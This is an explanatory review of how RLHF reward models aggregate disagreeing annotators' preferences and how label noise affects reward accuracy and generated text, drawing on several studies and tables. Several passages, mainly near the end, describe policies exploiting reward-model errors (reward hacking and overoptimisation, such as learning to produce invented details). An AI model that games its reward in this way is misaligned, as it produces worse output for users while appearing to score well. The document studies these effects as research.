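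A 60–40 vote produces a gap of 0.41 whether all annotators lean slightly towards B, two camps firmly want different summaries, or 40% of the labels are mistakes. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of 60% more precise but doesn't help to tell these cases apart, because the labels affect the loss only through p. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats RLHF as a form of voting, likewise notes that when the vote is evenly split, one comparison from each annotator can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one with two strongly opposed halves.

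According to results that Halpern and colleagues review, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough to detect differences in what annotators prefer, given some assumptions about the structure of their preferences. Suppose annotators see two pairs, each with a detailed summary and a brief one. If nobody cares about length, their choices on the two pairs will be unrelated, and about a quarter of them will pick the detailed summary both times. If half want detail and half want brevity, about half will pick the detailed summary both times. Researchers can see this difference only if they know which labels came from the same person, and the standard loss doesn't use that information.

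### One label per pair

Most projects collect only one label for each pair, so the vote on any pair is 100 to 0. Training on that pair alone would widen the score gap without limit in favour of the response its annotator chose. Only the other pairs can keep the gap moderate. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a detailed summary and a brief one, and 800 of the labels favour the detailed one. If the reward model finds nothing else in the text that predicts the labels, the loss is lowest when the detailed summary scores 1.39 higher in every pair. That gap corresponds to an 80% chance of preferring the detailed summary, which matches the overall split in the labels even though each pair was labelled only once.

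Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that the Bradley-Terry model was developed for contests like chess leagues, where each player meets many opponents, while RLHF datasets compare only a limited number of responses with one another. A response's score therefore depends heavily on how its text resembles that of responses to other prompts.

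A large network may also memorise the training labels. It can use details that identify a particular pair to fit that pair's label exactly, even if the label is wrong. The training loss then falls while predictions for new pairs get worse. In the example of the 1,000 summaries, a gap of 1.39 gives an average loss of 0.50 on new labels from the same population. A gap of 3 gives 0.65, almost as bad as the 0.69 from predicting 50–50 every time. Developers can therefore detect overconfidence with labels held out from training. They can't tell from the loss on those labels whether the model memorised mistakes or the sincere choices of a minority, because both affect it in the same way.

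Sharing information across pairs can also produce errors that no annotator made. Suppose a reward model can score summaries only by their length, and every annotator ranks a 100-word summary first, a 60-word one second and a 65-word one third. The longer summary wins two of the three comparisons, and in both it is much longer. The best fit therefore rewards length and scores the 65-word summary above the 60-word one, although every annotator preferred the shorter one.

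This example is artificially simple, but Halpern and colleagues describe a similar general result for reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. For any loss in a broad class that includes the usual one, there are cases in which the trained model reverses a unanimous preference. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. The result proves that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, rather than keeping them fixed.

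### A test on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models score two responses closer together when annotators disagree about which is better. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on the majority label for each pair and another on every annotator's label. All four models started from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 language model. They tested the models on 500 held-out examples from each dataset.

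They measured confidence as the probability that a reward model gave to the response it scored higher, which can't be lower than 0.5. They also used AUROC to test whether small score gaps could identify strongly divided pairs. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that isn't strongly divided. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

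| Measure | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence when no annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence when most annotators called a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AUROC for finding strongly divided pairs | 0.458 | 0.438 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
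| Accuracy in predicting individual annotators' choices | 0.663 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.678 |

Zhang and colleagues found similar reward gaps on divided and agreed pairs, even after training on every label. All four AUROC figures were slightly below 0.5, so a developer who used small gaps to detect disagreement would have done no better than by picking pairs at random.

Larger reward models had the same problem. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 0.76 even on MultiPref pairs that most annotators called ties, and its AUROC was 0.494. A model trained on merged labels to predict HelpSteer2's numerical grades gave an average gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.34 on strongly divided pairs and 0.86 on ties. Its gap on divided pairs was therefore closer to its gap on agreed pairs than to its gap on ties.

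The log-odds formula gives an evenly divided pair a gap of zero, but it applies only to pairs whose votes are in the training data, so these results do not contradict it. On a new pair, the gap will be small only if the model has learned which features of a text divide people. Training on all labels, including the minority's, seems instead to have made the models less confident in general, rather than only on divisive pairs. On MultiPref, their confidence fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where nobody opposed the majority, even though the prediction for such pairs should be close to 1.

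### Ranking responses by Borda count

A reward model gives each possible response to a prompt one score, which has to work in every comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied labels that depend partly on hidden context, meaning influences that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as who the annotator was. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on these labels ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to the others.

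The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly from a finite set of responses, and a score function that can give each response any value. It does not assume that any annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which extends the argument for a single pair:

1. Changing the score of a response y affects the loss on every pair that contains y. For a pair of y and z, the slope of the loss is σ(r(y) − r(z)) minus the actual share of people who prefer y to z.
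2. At the lowest loss, these slopes add up to zero. The average predicted chance of y winning therefore equals its average actual chance, which is its Borda count.
3. The average predicted chance depends on r(y) through the function f(t), the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. This function is the same for every response and always rises with t. (The average includes a comparison of y with itself, which counts as half a win and doesn't affect the ranking.)
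4. A higher score therefore always goes with a higher Borda count, and the reverse.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in step 2 to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating players in a tournament.

#### A vote that the majority loses

Suppose 55% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and also prefers A to C, both by 55 to 45, while everyone prefers B to C. The Borda counts are:

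- A: (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55
- B: (0.45 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.725
- C: (0.45 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.225

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to both B and C. Minimising the loss on these votes puts B's score 0.53 above A's, and A's score 0.99 above C's. The reward model would then predict that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. More labels wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. No three scores can reproduce all three pairwise votes, so training finds the closest fit.

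B gets the highest score because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. B's lead also depends on the comparisons with C, which nobody ranks first. If annotators compared only A and B, A would score 0.20 higher than B, which is the log-odds of 55 to 45.

Merging the labels by majority before training would also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this, and it replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Here A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none. The same annotators' opinions would therefore produce a reward model that favours B if the developer trains on individual labels, but A if the developer trains on majority labels.

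Siththaranjan and colleagues point out another known property of Borda counts: people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the 55% who want A could falsely report that they prefer C to B. B's Borda count would fall to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.50, leaving A first with 0.55. An annotator who sees one pair at a time would find this hard to do alone, because it requires knowing which other responses are competing and how other people will vote.

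### Strength of preference

Suppose that 80% of people slightly prefer A and 20% strongly prefer B. With these votes, A scores 1.39 higher than B, but whether A is also better on average depends on how much people care. If A is worth one point more than B to each person in the majority, and B is worth ten points more than A to each person in the minority, B is better on average by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points. If B were worth only two points more to each person in the minority, the labels would be the same, but A would be better by 0.4 points.

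Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but it could stop poorer students from learning how to afford college.

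They also prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The limitation is in the labels, so replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with another loss doesn't remove it. They show that the learned scores can put some responses in the wrong order even when the majority favours the response with the greater average benefit in every pair.

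Another of their results explains why strong preferences count no more than weak ones. A response's Borda count is its average percentile across each person's ranking of all the responses. If one person finds a response slightly better than all the others, and another person finds a different response vastly better than all the others, each response reaches the top percentile in that person's ranking, so the two preferences count equally.

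Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so its average value was still its own number. Option 1 therefore had the highest average value, but its Borda count works out to only 0.55, compared with almost 0.9 for options just below 0.8. The trained scores closely followed the Borda counts and departed from the average values.

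They also trained language-based reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A model trained on both halves gets no information about which standard applied to each comparison. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, this combined model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. On ordinary requests, the combined model scored the more helpful response higher 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model.

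The experiment shows that a single score can mix two standards in a way neither group of annotators intended. It is weaker evidence for the Borda theorem, because many other ways of combining the labels would also give results between those of the two specialised models.

### Which pairs annotators compare

The original theorem assumes that annotators see every pair of responses equally often. In practice, language models write most of the responses, and they produce some kinds of answer far more often than others. The proof in Halpern and colleagues also covers this case. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same source, training ranks responses by their average chance of being preferred to a random draw from that source. A response's rank therefore depends partly on what else the language model tends to write.

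In the three-response example, B scores higher than A only if C makes up more than 10% of the draws. Suppose the language model writes C 5% of the time, so A scores highest. If the model later writes C and close paraphrases of it 20% of the time, B scores highest instead, even though nobody's opinion of any response has changed.

Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-duplicates especially relevant to language models, which can express one answer in many ways. They describe a proposed correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, so adding another paraphrase has little effect. The resulting scores depend on which measure of text similarity the correction uses.

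A developer might deliberately collect more comparisons between certain responses, or pair each response with an edited version of itself, so the two responses in a pair aren't always drawn independently. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) covers the general case. It shows that the loss is a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between the actual and predicted vote shares for each pair. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

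A single score per response cannot reproduce every pattern of votes, because reward gaps add up. The gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If the log-odds of the votes add up in the same way, training with enough data recovers the correct vote share for every pair in the data, however often each one occurs. Otherwise, training fits the common pairs more closely at the expense of the rare ones.

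The three-response vote belongs to the second kind. The table shows the predictions with the lowest loss when annotators compare all three pairs equally often, and when they compare A with B ten times as often as each of the other pairs.

| Preference | Actual share | Prediction with equal frequencies | Prediction with A and B compared ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% | 53% |
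| A over C | 55% | 73% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 77% |

When all pairs are compared equally often, B has the highest score. With the extra comparisons of A and B, A leads by 0.11. The developer would have changed the winner by choosing which pairs to send to annotators.

Pukdee and colleagues also tested what happens to such errors as the dataset grows. They simulated one set of preferences that Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce and another that they could not. With about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted shares was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. In both cases, more data moved the scores towards the closest fit that the theory predicts, but for the second set even that fit gives the wrong shares.

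According to the analysis, the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the votes if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses look like independent draws from two separate sources. This condition fails when the preferred response is made by editing the rejected one. Developers can use the condition to judge whether the model suits their data, but Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that testing it on real text is difficult.

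The choice of pairs also affects how well a reward model handles new material. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on responses from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. For each training set, they calculated connectivity, which measures how well the set's comparisons determine the score differences that matter in the test. They also measured the average size of the reward gaps.

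| Training data | Average reward gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to UltraFeedback's general requests and produced the least accurate models. But HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and produced a slightly less accurate model, so connectivity doesn't reliably rank datasets by accuracy. The test labels also came from another reward model, not people. The experiment shows how well knowledge carried over between datasets, but not whether the scores represented divided opinions fairly.

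Developers could also try to choose more informative pairs from the start. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports that selecting pairs with a method based on the Borda and Copeland rules produced better overall rankings than selecting them at random. This result applies when the number of annotations is almost unlimited.

### For and against Borda-style scores

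The Borda count works well when disagreement comes from random error. Suppose there is a correct ranking and annotators misjudge every pair at the same rate, less than half the time. A better response will win more of its comparisons than a worse one, so the mistakes narrow the reward gaps without changing the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for benefits that vary at random. If the variation follows the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses, then under mild conditions the learned scores rank responses by average benefit. Errors can change the order when they favour a particular kind of response, as when annotators repeatedly miss mistakes in long answers.

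The Borda count can also be defended when people want different things. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable responses over ones that divide people. In the three-response vote, choosing A gives 55% of people their favourite and 45% their last choice, while choosing B gives everyone their first or second choice. A developer who can deploy only one answer might well prefer B, especially if a bad answer does more harm than an excellent one does good. When each response can have its own score, the Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference.

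Ignoring the strength of preferences can also be an advantage. A rule that added up everyone's stated benefits would give the most influence to whoever reported the most extreme ones, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. Comparisons limit that influence, but they sometimes fail to account for a minority with a great deal at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

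Critics have long argued that rewarding broad acceptability favours bland options. A distinctive poem that half of readers love and half dislike can have a lower Borda count than a competent one that most readers rank in the middle. The stronger objection for reward models is that the result depends on which responses are compared. Elections usually have a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce any number of responses, and developers rarely choose which ones to compare with a voting rule in mind. Adding paraphrases of a response can therefore change which response scores highest, and even someone who favours compromise has little reason to accept that.

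Halpern and colleagues also review work on how much average benefit choosing the Borda winner could lose in the worst case. Distortion measures this loss as the highest available average benefit divided by the average benefit of the selected response. The analysis assumes that benefits range from 0 to 1 and that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, with a sensitivity η that is higher when people choose their preferred response more consistently. For large η, the Borda winner's worst-case distortion is at least about η and grows no faster than η². But no method that receives one anonymous comparison from each annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, so much of the possible loss comes from the labels rather than the voting rule.

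A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves that η/2 limit. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against those of any other policy, without reducing the comparisons to a score for each response. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the resulting policy produces a mixture of responses. In the 55–45 vote, without a KL penalty, the policy would always produce A, the response that 45% of people rank last.

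## How label noise lowers the quality of generated text

Wrong labels can lower the quality of generated text because the reward model learns to score some poor responses above better ones, and the policy then learns to produce more of the responses that score too highly. When researchers deliberately reverse a share of the labels, the policies they train produce worse text. The drop in quality is fairly small while less than about 30% of the labels are wrong, but it grows quickly as the share approaches 50%.

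### From a wrong label to a worse response

Random mistakes would not change the order of a reward model's scores if it could learn from unlimited labels. Real datasets contain only a few examples of many faults, so chance matters. Suppose nine training pairs each contain one summary with an invented date, and the other summary is better every time. If annotators mislabel each pair independently and with the same probability, the wrong labels will sometimes outnumber the right ones:

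| Share of labels that are wrong | Chance that most of the nine labels favour the invented date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |

Each additional ten percentage points of label noise lowers the quality of generated text more than the previous ten. A reward model has to learn to recognize many faults in text, and with more noise it ends up rewarding more of them.

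Annotators can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, describe the effect on training by splitting the expected loss for a response x into two parts:

expected loss = (1 − ρ(x)) × loss on the correct label + ρ(x) × loss on a wrong label

ρ(x) is the probability that the label for x is wrong. If annotators overlook invented details in most long summaries, ρ(x) is above one half for those summaries, and the reward model reaches the lowest loss by learning the wrong labels. This can happen even when the overall noise rate is low, if such summaries are rare.

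Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, trained a standard reward model from Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, on 40,000 preference pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They then tested it on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The model scored the better response higher only 33.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The fault was systematic, but they did not trace it to wrong labels.

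Policy training can make a rare fault common. Suppose 2% of the reference model's summaries contain an invented detail, and the reward model scores those summaries one point above the rest. With β = 0.2, the policy that maximises the usual objective multiplies the odds of such a summary by e⁵, or about 148, so 75% of its summaries would contain an invented detail. Even if training stops before this optimum, an error in a small part of the training data can affect much of the output.

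### Reversing labels under controlled conditions

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, controlled how many preference labels were wrong to measure the effect on generated text. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations from HH-RLHF. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model on human comparisons and counted a label as wrong if it contradicted this model's scores. The policy was T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, it wrote eight responses to each prompt, and Gao and colleagues grouped these responses at random into four pairs.

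The gold reward model supplied the correct label for each pair. Gao and colleagues then introduced errors in three ways, at rates from 5% to 50%:

- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability, like a lapse of attention.
- Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fall on pairs with similar gold scores.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's gold score before the comparison, as if an imperfect reward model had labelled the pairs.

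They trained the policy on these pairs with DPO and compared its responses to new prompts with the supervised model's. The win rate was the share of prompts on which the gold reward model scored the DPO-trained policy's response higher, so a win rate of 50% means training brought no improvement. They ran each experiment five to ten times with different random seeds.

Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%. At 50% noise, the labels carried no information about quality, and training made the model worse, with a win rate below 50%.

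The increasingly steep losses match the example of the nine pairs, in which the majority of labels usually remains correct until the noise rate is high. This pattern suggests that reducing noise from 45% to 35% would improve the text much more than reducing it from 20% to 10%. The earlier estimates of 27% for the Reddit labels and 37% for HH-RLHF fall on either side of the point where losses begin to grow. But those estimates measured noise against researchers' choices, not a gold reward model, so this curve doesn't directly show how much real noise lowers text quality.

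At the same noise rate, the three kinds of error did similar harm. Errors on close pairs, where the two responses are almost equally good, may have done this much harm because the win rate counts a narrow defeat as much as a heavy one.

All three kinds of error may be milder than real ones because none consistently favours a particular type of response. Even the Gaussian errors are independent across responses, whereas a real reward model that overrates one long summary will probably overrate others too. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when annotators share a habit, such as overlooking mistakes in long answers.

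The same gold reward model provided the correct labels and judged the results. This makes the noise rate exact, but the win rate then measures how well the policy learned that model's preferences, and people might have judged some of the results differently. For example, if the gold reward model scores long summaries too highly, a policy that learns to write longer ones will appear to improve.

Gao and colleagues used DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their results show how noisy labels affect generated text, but not whether a reward model would misrank responses or a policy would exploit its errors. The policy also learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it never received a score for a new response during training. Gao and colleagues expect similar results with other training methods, including PPO, but say this needs testing.

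### Training on pairs with high or low agreement

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared existing pairs on which annotators had agreed to different degrees, instead of reversing labels. It used the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and kept only pairs that more than one annotator had labeled. It then made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from these. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one matched the original data's spread of agreement levels, and one was a random selection.

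The study trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and measured each model's accuracy on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on a range of agreement levels improved fastest and became the most accurate. The model trained on low-agreement comparisons improved the slowest and remained clearly less accurate than the others.

To find out what the reward models had learned about quality, the study compared their scores with experts' ratings of machine-written summaries of news articles. The experts rated coherence, consistency with the article's facts, fluency and relevance. The table gives the Kendall rank correlation between the scores and the ratings, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For comparison, it includes ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference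 summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

| Source of the scores | Coherence | Relevance | Factual consistency | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Reward model, highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
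| Reward model, spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Reward model, random selection | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

The low-agreement model did worst on all four qualities. The ranking of the other reward models is less clear. On coherence and relevance, the model trained on a spread of agreement levels did better than the one trained on the highest-agreement data, but it did much worse on factual consistency. Averaged over the four qualities, both scored about 0.57, while the model trained on a random selection scored higher, at 0.63.

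The differences between the spread and the random selection are another reason for caution. According to the study, these two sets had similar distributions of agreement, yet their correlations with factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69. Something other than agreement must have caused most of that difference, perhaps the particular pairs in each set. With only one set of each kind, chance could also explain some of the differences between the spread and the high-agreement set.

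The study trained T5-small, a much smaller language model than the reward models, to summarise Reddit posts. It then trained a policy with reinforcement learning using each reward model and scored the policies' summaries with ROUGE. The reward model trained on a spread of agreement levels produced the policy with the highest score on all three versions of ROUGE before it began to overfit. The low-agreement reward model produced the worst policy. With the high-agreement reward model, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L did not improve, even though that model had predicted human preferences and expert ratings well.

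ROUGE scores are weak evidence for this result. For every quality in the table above, ROUGE matches the experts' ratings less closely than the high-agreement and random-selection reward models do, so a policy could have written better summaries without scoring higher on ROUGE. The reference summaries that ROUGE relies on are also a doubtful standard for Reddit posts, because Stiennon and colleagues' annotators preferred the trained policy's output most of the time. Human ratings would have given stronger evidence that a mixture of agreement levels leads to better text.

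#### Noisy labels or close pairs

The poor results for low agreement may not be due only to noisy labels, because agreement also depends on how much the two responses differ in quality. In one example from the study, 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries about a road trip across the United States. Both summaries are about whether to revisit places from childhood or see new ones, and neither is obviously better. In another example, all 22 annotators chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man, perhaps because the other was disjointed.

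The road-trip pair would teach a reward model little even if every annotator had judged it carefully, because its two texts differ only slightly in wording and not clearly in quality. The even split might also reflect differences in taste, in which case neither label is wrong. The low-agreement set therefore combined unreliable labels, near-ties and possibly divided preferences, and its results can't show how much each contributed.

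The labels in the high-agreement set are probably reliable, but many of its pairs contain an obvious difference, such as a grammatical error. A reward model can learn to penalize such errors without learning to choose between two competent summaries. That choice matters more near the end of training, when most of a policy's summaries are competent. This is the study's explanation for why a mixture worked better. It is plausible, but the study did not test it separately.

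To separate noise from difficulty, researchers would need to keep the pairs fixed and change only the labels, as Gao and colleagues did. Comparing the two studies suggests that low agreement is a poor measure of label noise. Removing every disputed pair would remove wrong labels, but also many of the hardest comparisons. The evidence for a mixture comes from one task, summarisation, and one very small policy, so it may not apply to longer conversations or larger models.

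### When a better reward model improves the text

A reward model can be unreliable for reasons other than wrong labels, and these cases can help show whether its faults affect the generated text. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied reward models that fail to respond when a small change to the prompt calls for a different answer. In one of their examples, one question asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the other asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). For each question, a consistent reward model should score the correct answer above the other.

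Standard reward models with 7 billion parameters chose correctly only 53.6% of the time, averaged over four datasets, which is little better than guessing. Three members of the research team tried 100 of the items, and their majority choice was right 82.8% of the time.

Shen and colleagues then trained two policies to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Both started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model LLaMA. One was trained with a standard reward model, and the other with a reward model first trained on pairs of similar questions with different answers. Human raters judged both policies' answers to 500 new questions on three qualities, scoring each quality 0% for "no", 50% for "partly" or "unsure", and 100% for "yes".

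Average usefulness was 50.9% with the standard reward model and 57.8% with the more consistent one, a statistically significant difference. Relevance (92.4% versus 92.2%) and factuality (49.1% versus 50.0%) hardly changed. On a separate set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 also scored the policy trained with the more consistent reward model higher, giving it an average of 3.89 out of 10 for single replies and 3.18 for longer exchanges, compared with 3.44 and 2.39 for the policy trained with the standard one.

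In one example, a user asks whether "lemonade" is countable and whether it is correct to order "a lemonade". According to the answer from the policy trained with the more consistent reward model, the word is usually uncountable but can also mean a glass of lemonade. The other policy's answer says that the word can't refer to a single glass, and then recommends ordering "a lemonade with my meal". The raters may have noticed differences like this. Shen and colleagues observed that the second policy's answers often became less useful as they went on.

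This experiment shows that improving a reward model can improve the generated text. It provides no evidence that wrong labels caused the original inconsistency, because Shen and colleagues changed the reward model's training examples without varying the noise in the labels. Other reward models with the standard training might also have different faults.

Their results also show why accuracy on ordinary preference pairs is an incomplete test. Averaged across the four datasets, training on similar questions raised response consistency from 53.6% to 64.2%, but accuracy on ordinary pairs rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have dismissed the improvement as too small to matter. However, the policy experiment used only one of the four datasets, so these averages don't show how much usefulness changes with accuracy.

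### Label-reversal experiments from 2026

In two 2026 papers, researchers reversed labels to compare noise-resistant methods with standard reward models. Duan and colleagues measured how well the reward models predicted preferences, while Pan and colleagues also trained policies and judged the text those policies generated.

#### Effects on reward-model accuracy

Duan and colleagues trained standard Bradley-Terry reward models from two small language models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B. They used either 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, with either the original labels or 25% of the labels reversed at random. They tested the reward models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench, a public benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning.

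| Model and number of training pairs | Same collection, original labels | Same collection, 25% reversed | RewardBench, original labels | RewardBench, 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% | 75.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

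Reversing a quarter of the labels lowered scores by between two and just over three percentage points on pairs from the same collection. On RewardBench, scores fell by three to eight points with 40,000 training pairs, but by only about one point with 400,000. This fits the idea that random noise is most harmful when training data is scarce.

If a quarter of the labels are reversed at random, a developer should need roughly four times as many labels to make up for the noise. The reversals halve the average margin by which right labels outnumber wrong ones, and random fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of labels. In the experiment, ten times as many labels were slightly more than enough for Gemma 2B and just enough for Gemma 2 2B on pairs from the same collection.

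The losses in the table probably understate the damage, because Unified-Feedback will contain some wrong labels too, including in the pairs Duan and colleagues used for testing. If 20% of the test labels were wrong at random, a true loss of five points in accuracy would appear as a loss of three. The scores also vary unpredictably between categories, so results in any single category deserve little weight. Gemma 2 2B fell from 75.0% to 53.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions after training on 40,000 pairs with reversed labels, but with 400,000 pairs, Gemma 2B rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on those questions after the reversal.

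These figures don't directly measure the quality of generated text. Duan and colleagues also trained policies and asked people to compare the policies' responses, but they didn't describe reversing any labels for those experiments. A three-point loss in reward model accuracy could leave the text almost unchanged if the new errors are scattered, or make it much worse if they all favour a kind of response that the policy can easily learn to write.

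#### Effects on the text

Pan and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades the severity of any harm in each response. They converted the grades into two classes, so the labels applied to single responses rather than to preference pairs. They then reversed some of the labels, trained several reward models to predict them, and used these models to train policies.

They used the reward models to train two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA2-7B, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy generates several responses to each prompt and is updated to make those that score above the group's average more likely. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 then judged how safely the policies responded to three sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

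With the standard reward model, Qwen2.5-7B had safety scores of 0.727, 0.217 and 0.658 on the three sets, and LLaMA2-7B had 0.953, 0.784 and 0.782. A reward model designed to resist label noise raised all six scores by 0.012 to 0.051. Pan and colleagues conclude that the standard reward model had learned from the wrong labels and that the policies had exploited its errors.

The results are consistent with that explanation, but the comparison doesn't include a standard reward model trained on the original labels, so nobody can calculate how much of the shortfall came from the noise. The noise-resistant method might have improved safety even with correct labels, for example by making the reward model less sensitive to unusual responses. The low score of 0.217 may also be due more to Qwen2.5-7B and the difficulty of that set of prompts than to label noise, since LLaMA2-7B scored 0.784 on the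 same set.

These results are also limited because a single language model judged the responses, and it judged only whether they were safe. A policy that refused more requests could score better on these prompts while becoming less helpful with ordinary ones. The experiment by Gao and colleagues used older and smaller models, but it remains better evidence of how much label noise lowers quality because it compared policies at many known noise rates.

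### Whether noise worsens overoptimisation

Noisy labels could make a policy worse without causing overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while quality falls. Suppose the quality of a model's responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation to each score. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be 2.5 above the mean on average, but the response's quality will be only 1.25 above. With error-free scores, its quality would be 1.77 above the mean on average.

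If the developer instead chooses from 405 responses, the average score rises to 4.2 and the quality to 2.1. The scores become more misleading as the number of responses grows, but quality still improves. Independent errors make selection less effective without making the chosen responses worse. Quality can fall only if the largest errors favour responses worse than those the developer would otherwise have chosen.

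Wrong labels can produce errors of that kind, even when the mistakes are random. In the example of the nine pairs, a reward model that happened to learn from mostly wrong labels would overrate invented dates in every summary, including new ones. More noise creates more such faults, and a policy optimised strongly for a higher score is more likely to find them. This is a good theoretical reason to expect label noise to worsen overoptimisation, and Duan and colleagues also name noisy annotation as one of its causes.

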